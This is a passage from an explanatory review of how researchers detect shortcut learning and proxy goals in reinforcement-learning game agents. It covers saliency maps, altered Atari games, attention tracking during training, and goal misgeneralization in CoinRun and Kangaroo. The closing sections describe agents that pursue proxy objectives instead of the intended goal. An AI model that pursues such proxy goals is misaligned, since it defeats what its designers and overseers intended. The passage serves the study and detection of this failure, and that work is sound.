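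The masked agents still failed when the researchers changed the rules of some other games, so masking does not solve the problem in general. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues nevertheless present the Pong result as contradicting the claim that solving the problem requires a symbolic description of the game, such as a SCoBot's list of objects and relations. They are right that an agent can avoid the shortcut without one. But Delfosse and colleagues valued readable rules mainly as a way to find such problems, and a masked network is no easier to read than an ordinary one. All six kinds of agent scored 21 in the ordinary game, and only the tests with hidden and lazy opponents revealed which ones could play without the cue.

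## Changing the game to test for a shortcut

The lazy opponent exposed the Pong agents by changing how the game behaved while keeping every object on the screen. Atrey and colleagues had already proposed a general procedure for such tests, as a remedy for the untested claims in their survey. It starts from the three-part wording that they recommend for claims about saliency maps:

X is salient ⟹ the agent has learned R, resulting in behaviour B

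Here X is a set of things on the screen, R is a representation and B is a behaviour. The researcher then changes X and checks whether the saliency and the behaviour change as they should if the claim is true.

To test for a shortcut, researchers should change the game's state, meaning the positions and numbers from which the game draws its picture. Most saliency methods change pixels instead. The game would never draw a blurred patch, so the network's response to one may be poor evidence of how the agent plays. Atrey and colleagues used ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games that lets researchers set the state directly. They trained one agent for Breakout and one for Amidar with A2C, a close relative of A3C, and computed gradient maps, blur maps and maps made by hiding whole objects.

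They also classify changes by what else each change disturbs. A "distortion" alters pixels but not the game's state. A "semantics-preserving" change, such as mirroring the whole scene, alters the state but keeps the concept under test. A "fat-hand" change, a term from causal inference, is imprecise and also alters other things that matter.

### The tunnel in Breakout

Many researchers have described Breakout agents as digging a tunnel through the wall and aiming the ball at it. In the format above, the claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, which makes it move the paddle to send the ball there.

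Atrey and colleagues started with a frame in which the tunnel was highly salient, then slid the brick wall sideways. The tunnel's saliency weakened when the wall moved left and grew when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so its distance from the tunnel might have explained the change. To test this, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original saliency pattern did not return. Mirroring the bricks alone, or the bricks, ball and paddle together, did not restore it either.

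The full mirror image is the most informative of these changes because the ball, paddle and tunnel keep their positions relative to one another. An agent with a general idea of a tunnel should treat the original and mirrored scenes alike. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency depended heavily on the tunnel's location, and that the popular claim "does not hold for all possible tunnels".

A narrower version of the claim could still be true. An agent that usually opens the wall in the same place gets little practice with tunnels elsewhere, so it could have learned to aim at that one spot. The experiment also tested only part of the claim, because Atrey and colleagues report what happened to the saliency, in pictures of individual frames, but not where the agent sent the ball. Shots towards a tunnel that had moved would show that the agent aims at tunnels, whatever its saliency map looked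 like, while shots towards the old position would show that it had learned a location. Counting both kinds of shot over a few hundred altered frames would settle this.

The result therefore casts more doubt on the maps as evidence that agents aim at tunnels than on the idea itself. The same concern applies to the Breakout agents studied by Greydanus and Lapuschkin. Their maps also highlighted the area around the tunnel, but neither team moved the tunnel to see whether the saliency would move with it.

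### The score and the enemies in Amidar

In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the player has to cover every passage on a board while avoiding enemies. In the maps that Atrey and colleagues computed, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. One possible reason is that the game is deterministic, so the agent could use the score to tell where it was in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues claimed that the agent had learned to use the score as a guide and therefore took similar paths from game to game.

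They tested this by changing the score in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number from 1 to 200 at the same intervals
- fixing it at one value for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and lowering it by 1 to 20 at every step

They then averaged the reward and the saliency over 50 samples for the first 1,000 steps. All four changes affected the total reward, usually because the agent died early. The two that made the score vary erratically hurt the reward most clearly. The saliency on the score hardly changed.

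This experiment partly supports the suspicion that agents use the displayed score, which Zahavy and colleagues had raised from gradient maps alone. The score display affected how this agent played, but the results fit less well with the idea that it had memorised a route. An agent that used the score to look up its next move should play at least as badly when the score stays fixed as when it jumps. The jumping scores did more damage, which may instead be because sudden changes in the digits disturb a network that had only ever seen the score rise.

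The maps could not distinguish these possibilities because they measure how the agent reacts when a researcher blurs, hides or slightly alters the digits. An agent may react the same way to the loss of the digits whatever number they show. Atrey and colleagues write more generally that saliency leaves the agent's behaviour "underdetermined".

As further evidence, they compared how far the reward and the saliency each moved from their values in the original game. The correlations were weak, ranging from −0.10 to 0.29 across the three kinds of map. They describe the object-map correlations as insignificant for all but one of the four changes, but their table lists three as significant and one as not. Even the significant correlations may partly reflect how they handled early deaths. When an agent died, they set its saliency to zero and held its reward at the last value, so a death changed both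 measures at once.

The other Amidar test examined whether enemies became more salient as they approached the player. Atrey and colleagues had that impression from the maps, and it suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency on the object maps ranged from about −0.3 to 0.1, depending on the enemy. When the researchers moved enemies closer or farther away, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

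The blur maps are less clear. In ordinary play, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when close, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. That pattern mostly disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies themselves, so distance was probably not the cause. The cause could have been something that tends to accompany closeness, such as an enemy's position on the board. Without the intervention, the ordinary frames would have seemed to confirm the impression.

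As with the tunnel, the researchers did not test the claimed behaviour. An agent may avoid enemies without its saliency rising smoothly as they approach. Atrey and colleagues recommend saliency maps for exploring and forming hypotheses, and say that explanations need other evidence.

### Rewriting the console's memory

ToyBox requires someone to rewrite each game. *HackAtari*, the program used to create the lazy opponent, edits the memory of the original games instead. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross ten lanes of traffic, Delfosse and colleagues found the memory cells that hold each car's colour and those that control its movement. Writing 0 into the colour cells at every step turns all the cars black. Writing the same number into the movement cells makes them drive side by side. Other changes, such as a new starting position, take effect only when a game starts, and a third set changes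 the reward.

The first release, in 2024, had 50 variations, and the collection has since grown to more than 200. The variations are made by editing the game's memory, and *JAXtari* points out that this method can alter only what is stored there. In Kangaroo, it can remove the monkeys but cannot move the ladders, whose positions are not in memory. Many of the variations therefore delete an enemy or stop something from moving, which can change much of the game at once.

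In their 2025 study, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues used this collection to test agents on simplifications, which are changed versions of a game that people find no harder than the original. Most earlier robustness tests had made games harder. If an agent's score drops in a harder game, the difficulty may explain the drop, since people's scores would drop too. But difficulty doesn't seem to explain a drop in a game that people find easier, so the researchers attribute it to shortcuts.

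### The study of 17 games

The study covered 17 games, with 30 variations according to its text and 32 according to a figure and a table. The researchers took agents trained only on the original games and tested them on the variations. The pixel-based agents were the same six kinds that faced the lazy opponent in Pong.

IMPALA lost the least of the pixel-based agents, but its score still fell by more than half on 10 of 15 games. One of the clearest failures was in a version of Freeway where the cars are visible but stand still. The chicken can walk across safely, but the agents often failed to cross.

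Object-based agents also did worse when the game changed. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues tested PPO-trained agents that received masks or lists of objects instead of the full picture. These agents coped better when a variation changed only how the game looked, but not reliably better when it changed how things moved or behaved. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues found the same pattern with their masked agents.

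Some of the resistance to visual changes comes from the input itself. A binary mask shows a red car and a black car as the same white box, so recolouring cannot affect an agent that sees only such masks, as long as the program still finds the cars. The agent's unchanged performance is therefore not evidence that it learned to ignore colour. Masks are still useful as a practical remedy. *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2026) reports that giving each type of object its own image substantially improved performance under changes the agents had not trained on, and that adding these images to the ordinary pixels also helped.

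The human comparison covered 15 games, and most people's scores held steady or improved on the simplified versions. The paper's main text gives 134 participants, but an appendix describes recruiting 160 people and keeping 128. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues posted the paper in May 2025 and had not revised it by January 2026, so the difference remains unexplained. It matters little to the result because, if each person played one game, either number gives eight or nine people per game. That is enough to show a large improvement but not to detect a small decline.

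People also had the advantage of being able to learn during the test, which the scores do not show. A person who sees that the cars have stopped can work out within seconds what this means and change tactics, whereas the agents could not learn because their networks stayed fixed. The comparison supports the paper's claim that agents lack people's ability to adapt. It is weaker evidence about shortcuts, because a person who had relied on a shortcut in the original game could have dropped it as soon as it stopped working.

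### Easier for whom?

The argument from simplifications assumes that changes that make a game easier for people don't make it harder for agents. The earlier *HackAtari* experiments can be used to check this, because Delfosse and colleagues also trained new PPO agents on the changed games. Each agent trained for 10 million frames, and the human averages come from at least three people per game.

| Game and change | Trained on original, tested on original | Trained on original, tested on change | Trained and tested on change | People, original | People, change |
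|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |
| Freeway, cars at one speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Freeway, cars in one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Frostbite, ice stands still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
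| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |

Call the three agent scores in each row A, B and C, from left to right. The fall from A to B then splits into two parts:

A − B = (A − C) + (C − B)

The difference A − C remains even when an agent has trained on the changed game, so it reflects the game itself. Only C − B, which is what the original agent loses by having trained on the original version, can be evidence of a shortcut.

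In Ms. Pac-Man, scores fall by 1,856 points. Agents trained on the altered maze score only 84 points less than agents do in the original, so the other 1,772 points come from having trained on a different maze. In Pong against the lazy opponent, agents trained on the altered game do slightly better than agents do in the original, so the loss from having trained on a different version is larger than the whole fall. In Kangaroo, the split assigns all 1,838 points of the fall to the change in the game and none to training, because an agent trained on the version without dangers also scores nothing, as does an agent that plays at random. Donkey Kong gives the same result.

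These two games are much easier for people but much harder for PPO. A person understands that the kangaroo should climb to her joey, which is easier when nothing is in the way. The agent has to stumble on a reward before it can learn anything, and the reward it could find came from the monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues tested this explanation by starting the kangaroo on a random floor, sometimes close to the joey, and agents then learned to reach the joey.

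A fall in score in these games can therefore happen because the change made the game harder for the agent. The fall still confirms that the original Kangaroo agents had not learned to climb. But removing the monkeys also removed the agents' source of points, so their score had to fall unless they had learned another way to score.

The new agents may have learned shortcuts that suit the changed game, such as a memorised route through the new maze, which would raise C and make the second part of the split look larger. The split also depends on how well the agents learned the original game. The Frostbite agents scored 313 where people averaged 4,916, so their small fall to 265 is weak evidence of how a competent agent would react.

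The human scores also need careful interpretation. In Freeway, people's average score rose from 21.7 to 29.3 when all the cars became black. Black cars seem unlikely to make the road easier to cross, so this gain probably reflects practice or chance. Practice or chance may also have raised people's scores on changes that do make a game easier. Boxing with one arm is harder for people too, so it is not a simplification by the 2025 study's standard.

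### What a fall in score proves

Even when the changed game is no harder, an agent's score can fall for more than one reason. The agent may have relied on a cue that the change removed, or the network may have handled the unfamiliar picture badly, as one might suspect when Pong's opponent is invisible.

The games in *JAXtari* are close enough to the originals that agents learn them at a similar pace, but agents trained on the originals do not transfer directly. Minor details of the program or different random numbers can be enough to disrupt them. Nobody designed these differences to remove a cue, and a person would barely notice them. If an agent can fail under such small changes, its failure under a larger one may reflect unfamiliarity rather than a specific shortcut.

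The term "shortcut" is less useful if it covers any dependence on minor details. Such dependence could be counted as a shortcut, since the designers wanted an agent that could play the game in general. But then every large drop in score would reveal a shortcut, and the word would mean little more than "failed to generalise". Researchers could no longer use it to identify what to fix.

When an agent's score falls in a new situation, the agent may still be competent but pursuing the wrong objective, or it may have stopped doing anything useful. Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey draw this distinction in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and point out that the two failures carry different risks. The score alone doesn't show which failure occurred, which was also the difficulty with the Pong agents that missed the ball.

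In Freeway with the cars stopped, an agent's score may be little help in judging whether it learned a shortcut. Suppose an agent has learned to wait when a car is just ahead and to walk once the car has passed. If the car never moves, the agent may wait indefinitely. Its rule would be sensible in the original game, and arguably not a shortcut. A different agent may move by a memorised rhythm and ignore the cars. Stopping them should then make no difference, unless the still picture disrupts its rhythm.

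Either fault could look worse than it is if the agent stalls, as the Breakout agent did. In ordinary Freeway, the moving traffic keeps changing the screen, so one bad decision delays the agent only briefly. When the cars are parked, an agent that chooses to stand still keeps seeing the same screen and can stay stuck for the rest of the game. Testing the agent with and without occasional random actions would show how much of the drop in score comes from stalling.

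Blüml, Tatai and colleagues conclude that their results uncover "agents' consistent reliance on shortcuts", although they list how to interpret the drops in score among the study's limitations. The results do show that these agents consistently depend on features of the training game that people can do without. This finding is important, especially because it holds for several algorithms and for object-based agents. Depending on the variation, the features may be spurious cues, lost sources of reward or just the usual look of the screen, and for most variations the scores aren't enough to tell which.

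### Which changes isolate a cue

The lazy opponent comes closest to isolating a shortcut because it breaks only the relation between the opponent's vertical position and the ball's. In the format of Atrey and colleagues, the claim would be that the opponent's paddle is salient, so the agent has learned to use it to position its own paddle, which results in the agent moving to wherever the opponent has stopped. The scores fit this claim but do not show whether the agent moves there.

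Making the cars in Freeway black also changes only one property of the game. The agents see the screen in grey, so to them only the cars' brightness changes. Their score fell from 31.4 to 24.6, while an agent playing at random scores 0. They evidently use the cars' brightness to some extent, but still manage most crossings without the familiar values. They might use brightness to tell lanes apart and so predict the cars' speed, or they might just have trouble detecting dark cars on the road. Shuffling the usual colours between the lanes would separate these explanations, because every car would look familiar but be in the wrong lane.

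Giving every car the same speed changes a broader property of the game. Each lane normally has its own speed, so an agent could time its crossing by memory. The fall to 20.4 fits that idea, but the cars now also form a solid row that the agent never saw in training. Changing the speed of one lane at a time would be a cleaner test, because an agent that watches the cars should adjust, while one that relies on timing should get hit in the lane that changed.

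Other variations change too much at once to show which cue an agent uses. Stopping all the cars in Freeway leaves the chicken as the only moving object. A new maze in Ms. Pac-Man changes the walls and all the routes. Delfosse and colleagues take the drop in performance as a sign that their agents follow a remembered path, which is plausible, but blocking one corridor of the familiar maze would test it more directly. Removing the shields in Space Invaders takes away the player's cover and also clears its line of fire. In Atrey and colleagues' terms, these are fat-hand changes, as is removing the monkeys from Kangaroo.

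Any of these tests would be stronger with a control change that looks just as strange but leaves the suspected cue intact. For the black cars, a researcher could darken the pavement at the edge of the road. If that lowered the score as much as the black cars did, the result with the cars would not be evidence that the agent uses them in a particular way. The random hint pixels that Greydanus gave the control agents served the same purpose in training.

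### A repeat by the same group

No other research group seems to have published a reply to the 2025 study. The closest is *JAXtari*, which shares many of that study's authors. It trained PPO agents for 10 million steps on 15 of its rewritten games, with three training runs per game, and tested them on all the ready-made modifications of those games. Scores fell on most of the modifications, including simplifications and changes only to an object's appearance. Some agents also rediscovered shortcuts from the original games, for example in Kangaroo and Bank Heist.

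The paper summarises the results with a measure of performance change, reported both as a signed value and as an absolute value. The absolute value stays well above zero, which the paper treats as evidence of consistent collapse. But the absolute value counts gains and losses alike, and ordinary variation between test games would keep it above zero even if the modifications had no effect. The signed value is the relevant evidence, and it was negative for most modifications.

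*JAXtari* is more cautious than the 2025 study about interpreting results. It acknowledges that some modifications may change the objective, the difficulty or the best strategy, which makes comparisons ambiguous. For instance, the software can turn a bonus into a penalty, and an agent that had learned the original game perfectly would still collect it and lose points. *JAXtari* recommends reporting visual changes, dynamics changes, reward changes, simplifications and harder versions separately.

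*JAXtari* has editable source code, so it could also run the narrower tests that are difficult in *HackAtari*, such as moving one ladder in Kangaroo while leaving the monkeys in place. If the agents then went to the ladder's old position, that would be evidence that they had memorised its location, whereas a lower score alone would not be.

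## Measuring attention during training

Most of the agents in the previous sections had finished training before anyone examined them. Researchers can also compute saliency maps throughout training and plot how much saliency falls on each object. The plot might show an agent starting to rely on a cue while there is still time to change its training. This takes thousands of maps, too many to judge by eye, so researchers have to reduce each map to one number per object.

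### Relative relevance in Breakout

Lapuschkin and colleagues add up the relevance on an object's pixels and then correct for the object's size:

r = (relevance on object / relevance in frame) × (area of frame / area of object)

An object with r = 1 has the same relevance per pixel as the frame's average. If the ball covers 20 of the 7,056 pixels in a frame and has 10% of the relevance, its r is 0.10 × 7,056 / 20, or about 35. If the bricks cover 1,000 pixels and have 60% of the relevance, their r is only about 4.2, although their total relevance is six times the ball's.

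The researchers trained a DQN on Breakout six times, each time for 200 stages of 100,000 updates, and saved a copy after every stage. They then showed all 1,200 copies the same frames, taken from the early and late parts of a game played by a fully trained agent. If each copy had produced its own frames, the early copies would rarely have opened a tunnel through the wall, leaving too few tunnel frames to measure attention on.

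Relevance on the ball rose first, before the agents could play even moderately well, and relevance on the paddle rose a few stages later. Relevance on the tunnel, which the researchers defined as the cleared parts of the wall's outermost columns, began to rise after 40 to 50 stages and levelled off after about 80.

Lapuschkin and colleagues explain this order by how long each object takes to affect the score. The ball's position predicts an immediate change in the score, the paddle matters because it keeps the ball in play, and a tunnel brings points much later. That is plausible, but the agents also had more practice with some objects than others. They saw the ball from the start of training and seldom saw a tunnel until they could play well enough to make one.

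The curves also varied with the agent's design. Agents with one fewer pattern-detecting layer were about five stages slower to respond to the ball and paddle, but ended with more relevance on the tunnel. Agents with the usual pattern-detecting layers but only one decision layer instead of two responded to the ball and paddle very early. They never focused on the tunnel, and they missed one ball in four.

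The size of the replay memory, the store of past play from which a DQN learns, also affected how relevance on the tunnel developed. With a memory of 50,000 moments instead of the usual million, relevance rose earlier and more gradually but stayed lower. With five million, it rose later, more abruptly and further. The researchers suggest that a large memory takes longer to discard early games, in which the agent played poorly.

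Gradient maps did not highlight the tunnel at any stage of training in any of the six runs. The LRP curve is also open to doubt, because the weights-only rule in the lowest layer works on patches of 8 by 8 pixels, so some relevance from bricks beside the gap can land inside it. This might inflate the curve, but it does not explain why the curve rises during training when the frames stay the same. The mirror test on another Breakout agent also showed that saliency on one tunnel does not necessarily carry over to a tunnel elsewhere.

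### The attention profile

Beylier and colleagues developed a similar measure and applied it to more agents, games and training conditions. They first released the study in November 2025 and published a revised version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

Their attention profile uses LRP twice. The first pass divides the network's output among the 512 neurons of its last hidden layer, and the researchers keep the smallest set of neurons that accounts for 90% of the total. The second pass starts from each of these neurons in turn and works down to the pixels. The attention on an object o is then

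h(o) = average over frames of Σₖ Rₖ × Rₖ(o)

where Rₖ is the relevance of neuron k to the output and Rₖ(o) is the share of neuron k's own relevance that falls on the object. If two neurons have relevance 0.6 and 0.3, and they place 50% and 10% of their relevance on the ball, the ball gets 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.33.

Unlike relative relevance, this measure does not correct for size, so an object can score highly just because it is large. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in a Pong game, attention on it was higher even in untrained networks. Comparing the same object between agents or stages of training is therefore safer than comparing different objects, such as a ball and a wall.

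The average covers the same 50 frames throughout training. In each frame, every listed object must be visible and no two may overlap. This keeps the numbers comparable but leaves out unusual moments, such as the one after a lost ball when the Breakout agent of Lapuschkin and colleagues stopped playing.

Beylier and colleagues designed their method partly in response to the survey by Atrey and colleagues, which had found so few tested claims. They take five precautions against reading a story into the maps:

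- They turn the maps into numbers for objects chosen beforehand.
- They follow those numbers through the whole of training.
- They compare groups of agents trained under controlled conditions.
- They test whether a difference in attention goes with a difference in behaviour.
- They repeat the main measurements with other saliency methods.

The behavioural tests matter most, because a saliency method could give steady, repeatable numbers that have little to do with what the agent does.

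### A second ball in Pong

To see how reward affects attention, the researchers wrote their own Pong in three versions.

| Version | First ball | Second ball |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | +1 for scoring, −1 for missing | none |
| Distractor | same | bounces like the first but never affects the reward |
| Dual | same | +1 for hitting it, −1 for missing it; passes through the opponent |

They followed ten A2C agents in each version. In all three versions, the agents attended first to the displayed scores, then to the ball or balls, then to the opponent's paddle, and last to their own paddle. Their results improved at about the time attention to their own paddle increased.

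The opponent's place in this order is interesting because the opponent is programmed to always stay level with the first ball, which makes it an even better stand-in for the ball than the opponent in Atari Pong. Beylier and colleagues do not report stopping or hiding the opponent, so their curves do not show whether these agents learned to follow it.

The reward affected which ball the agents attended to. In final profiles of 50 agents per version, the first ball had more attention than the second in the distractor game, and the reverse was true in the dual game. The separation between the two groups of profiles was 0.97, on a scale from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (completely separate). The distractor agents still gave the worthless second ball some attention.

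The researchers then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which the two balls arrived at the same time, too far apart for the paddle to reach both. Agents mostly hit the ball that received more attention in their profile. Distractor agents sometimes went for the worthless ball, which Beylier and colleagues describe as an unintended strategy.

It is not a shortcut, because hitting that ball earns nothing. The agents may have had trouble telling the balls apart. One was light grey and the other yellow, but the agents saw the game in greyscale, where the standard conversion gives the balls brightnesses of 236 and about 226 out of 255. If the opponent kept following the first ball during the trials, the opponent's position may have been an easier way to distinguish them.

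As a control, the researchers trained new agents with the colours swapped and got similar profiles. This rules out the possibility that the brighter ball attracts attention whatever its reward, but does not show what the agents use to distinguish the balls.

In *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, an earlier paper on the same games, Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024) give a better example of an attention profile leading to the discovery of a hidden dependence. They noticed that agents in the dual game paid more attention to the displayed scores than agents in the other versions. They then repeated the two-ball trials with all 861 combinations of displayed scores for each of 50 agents.

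The displayed scores affected which ball the agents chose. One group of agents mostly hit the first ball until their own displayed score approached 40, then tended to choose the second. The game ends at 41, so this switch may have been useful. Another group's choice depended on whether the opponent's displayed score was above or below 10, which has no obvious purpose. The researchers rescaled each agent's results before grouping them, so the published patterns don't show how large these effects were. Their order of work was still sound, because they used the profile to identify a possible cue and then changed only that cue.

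Reward also seems to affect attention outside games. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) compared three driving agents with the same design and training data but different rewards. Agents rewarded for navigation put up to 4.7 times as much attention weight on the planned route as agents without that reward. These weights are part of the network, as in the Enduro agent of Yang and colleagues, so they are not directly comparable with saliency.

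### Four algorithms on four Atari games

Beylier and colleagues also compared DQN, QR-DQN (a variant that predicts a range of outcomes), A2C and PPO on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. They trained ten agents for each algorithm on each game, using the same network design apart from the outputs. In every game, the final profiles differed more between algorithms than between agents trained with the same algorithm, with separation scores from 0.80 to 0.93. The algorithms also differed in settings such as the learning rate, so the learning rule may not be the only cause of these differences.

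In Breakout, all four agents first shifted their attention from the bricks and the displayed score to the ball and paddle, before their results improved noticeably. DQN and QR-DQN later shifted attention back to the bricks, which received about 60% of it by the end, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO. Final game scores split differently, with QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all reaching about 400 and DQN reaching about 200.

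Part of this gap may come from what the networks compute. A forecast of future reward depends on how many bricks remain, but the choice of action, which A2C and PPO compute separately, often has little to do with the bricks. Attention could therefore differ without affecting how the agents play.

To find out, the researchers changed the colour of the bricks every million steps of training and measured

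Δr = (score with new colours − ordinary score) / ordinary score

so that −1 means the agent lost its whole score. DQN and QR-DQN came close to −1 during training, while A2C and PPO stayed near 0. As a control, the researchers recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover a similar number of pixels. None of the four algorithms suffered.

This control, which most altered-game tests lack, makes it unlikely that the DQN agents failed just because the screen looked strange. A good player needs to know where the bricks are, so the bricks themselves are not a spurious cue, but their exact shade should not matter. High attention on the bricks correctly indicated a weakness but could not show that shade was the problem.

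A further experiment within DQN makes it less likely that the match between attention and fragility across only four algorithms is a coincidence. Beylier and colleagues varied the replay memory from 100 to a million moments, with three agents for each size. Attention on the bricks was about 25% with small memories and 60% with large ones, and DQN agents with small memories coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, so something else must contribute to its sensitivity. The increase in attention with memory size also fits Lapuschkin and colleagues' earlier finding that a larger memory led to more relevance on the tunnel.

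### Redundant senses in a simulated arm

In the last experiments, PPO agents used vision and proprioception, the sense of the body's own position and movement, to control a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. In one task, the agent had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour shown on a screen. The buttons never moved, and the agents gave proprioception more attention than vision. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents had learned where to reach, much as a person types without looking at the keys.

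The researchers trained ten new agents in a version of the task where the buttons shifted at random by 10 centimetres. These agents gave the buttons significantly more attention than ten agents trained with fixed buttons (p = 0.009). They take this as evidence that the original agents had overfitted to a redundant sense.

The evidence for that conclusion is indirect because it comes from comparing agents that had mastered their task with agents that had not. The new agents scored −4.5 on average, compared with 76.4 for the original agents. Moving the buttons for the original agents would have been a more direct test. If they had kept reaching for the old positions, that would have shown they were relying on memory.

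In a second task, parking a toy car with a joystick, attention on proprioception grew while most of the reward came from moving the hand to the joystick. Attention then shifted to vision as reward began to depend on the car's position. This shift was appropriate because the agent had to see the car to park it, so a change in attention does not necessarily indicate a fault.

### Where the saliency methods agree

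Both teams mainly used a form of LRP that follows only positive contributions. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) found that maps from this form hardly depend on a network's later layers, even though those layers produce the final decision.

Each layer mixes the relevance from the layer above using shares that are never negative. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the left and 30% to the right, and the second passes 40% to the left and 60% to the right. The left then receives 70% if all the relevance starts on the first neuron and 40% if it all starts on the second, so a difference of 100 percentage points has shrunk to 30. After four such layers the difference is less than one point, and the map looks almost the same wherever the relevance started.

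Sixt and colleagues found that an image classifier's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly identical on the same picture. The problem appeared even in a small network with six layers. They did not test game agents, but Atari agents typically have five layers, so their LRP curves may mostly reflect what the early layers respond to rather than what determines the choice of action.

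Gradient and blur maps do not have this fault, which makes it important that Beylier and colleagues repeated their main measurements with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring. Several results held with every method:

- Attention changed in broadly the same way early in training.
- The algorithms had distinct profiles in Breakout and Space Invaders.
- DQN and QR-DQN gave the bricks a large share.
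- The reward determined which Pong ball had more attention.

Other results varied by saliency method. SmoothGrad showed more attention on the bricks than the other methods did for A2C and PPO, the two algorithms that supposedly neglected them. In the custom Pong games, all three alternatives put more saliency on the agent's displayed score than LRP did, perhaps because their maps were blurrier and saliency spilled over from the nearby paddle. They also put over 60% of their saliency on the background. With gradients, average attention on the moving buttons was higher, but the statistical test was inconclusive.

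The agreement is also narrower than it may seem, because in the gradient and blurring versions Beylier and colleagues measured each pixel's effect on the last hidden layer, not on the network's final output. These checks support claims about what the network responds to, while the evidence for claims about what the agent does comes from the two-ball trials and the recoloured bricks.

### What the curves can warn of

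Attention often changed before the score did, so plotting it during training could give early warning that an agent is picking up a cue. The warning should come from a change in attention, or from the lack of an expected change, because the starting level means little. In every version of the custom Pong, attention on the displayed scores was high at the beginning, when the agents had learned almost nothing. In Breakout, it soon fell. An agent whose attention on the displayed scores stayed high, or rose again later, would be worth examining.

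Someone also has to list the objects beforehand. The edges of the aeroplane photographs that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied would probably not have been on anyone's list. A partial remedy is to count the rest of the screen as an extra object, as Beylier and colleagues did when they compared saliency methods. If that area's share of the saliency grows during training, the list may be missing something.

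Even a complete list of objects would not show how an agent combines them. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that their profile can obscure relations such as distances and speeds. The distance between the paddles, which revealed the readable Pong agent's shortcut, would appear in a profile only as attention on each paddle. Researchers could save copies of a Pong agent throughout training and test each one against the lazy opponent. The tests would show when the agent began to depend on the other paddle and whether the attention curve had changed by then.

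## Finding proxy goals before deployment

The lazy opponent is a good test because we know what a Pong agent should do with the ball. A proxy goal is harder to find than a spurious cue such as the opponent's paddle, because an agent that pursues the wrong goal can have a saliency map that looks like a good player's.

### Kangaroo

In Kangaroo, agents tend to punch monkeys instead of climbing to the joey. The readable agent that Delfosse and colleagues trained without human guidance averaged 2,777 points, close to the human reference score of 3,035, but didn't complete the level.

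The researchers then added a reward for walking in the correct direction along each floor, left on one and right on the next, and a smaller reward for moving up. Agents trained with these rewards completed the level and averaged 4,050 points.

The 4,050 points don't fit well with Delfosse and colleagues' explanation that punching earns more than climbing, because the climbing agents outscored the punching ones. The comparison is rough, since the unguided scores varied widely between training runs and the guided agents also had a shorter list of inputs. Still, agents may punch monkeys partly because those points are easier to find. In that case, helping agents explore could be as effective as changing the reward.

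A researcher can easily detect the proxy goal in Kangaroo without a saliency map, just by counting how often the agent reaches the joey in the ordinary game.

### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. Getting the coin and going to the right-hand end require the same moves, so an observer can't tell from ordinary play which goal an agent has learned.

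In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on 100,000 such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from cases like Kangaroo, where the reward itself may favour the wrong behaviour. In CoinRun the reward was correct, and the agents scored poorly on it once the coin moved.

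Without a baseline, the agent's success rate could have been mistaken for a half-learned skill. In a later repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because a character that runs through a level often hits the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues used a similar baseline, counting how often an agent would touch a coin it could not see. Their agents missed the coin slightly less often than this baseline, so the coin may have had a small influence.

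The researchers also computed gradient maps of the value estimate. These highlighted the wall at the end of the level at least as much as the coin, and sometimes highlighted enemies and saws. The researchers concluded only that the wall seemed to matter more than the coin, which might still matter somewhat. A direct comparison over 950 images from different stages of the levels was more informative. It showed no discernible difference in the average value estimate whether or not a coin was present.

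The maps suggested that the agent's goal was to reach the wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. The part of the network that predicts reward had learned to value the wall, while the part that chooses actions had learned to move right. A value map could not have revealed this second goal, and a policy map might not have either, because a direction has no pixels to highlight.

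In another of their games, an agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only the chests bring reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Any competent player of this game needs to see the keys, so a saliency map that highlights them would not reveal the fault.

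### Wrong goal or breakdown?

Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal way to tell a wrong goal from a loss of competence. For the path τ that an agent takes, they compare two probabilities:

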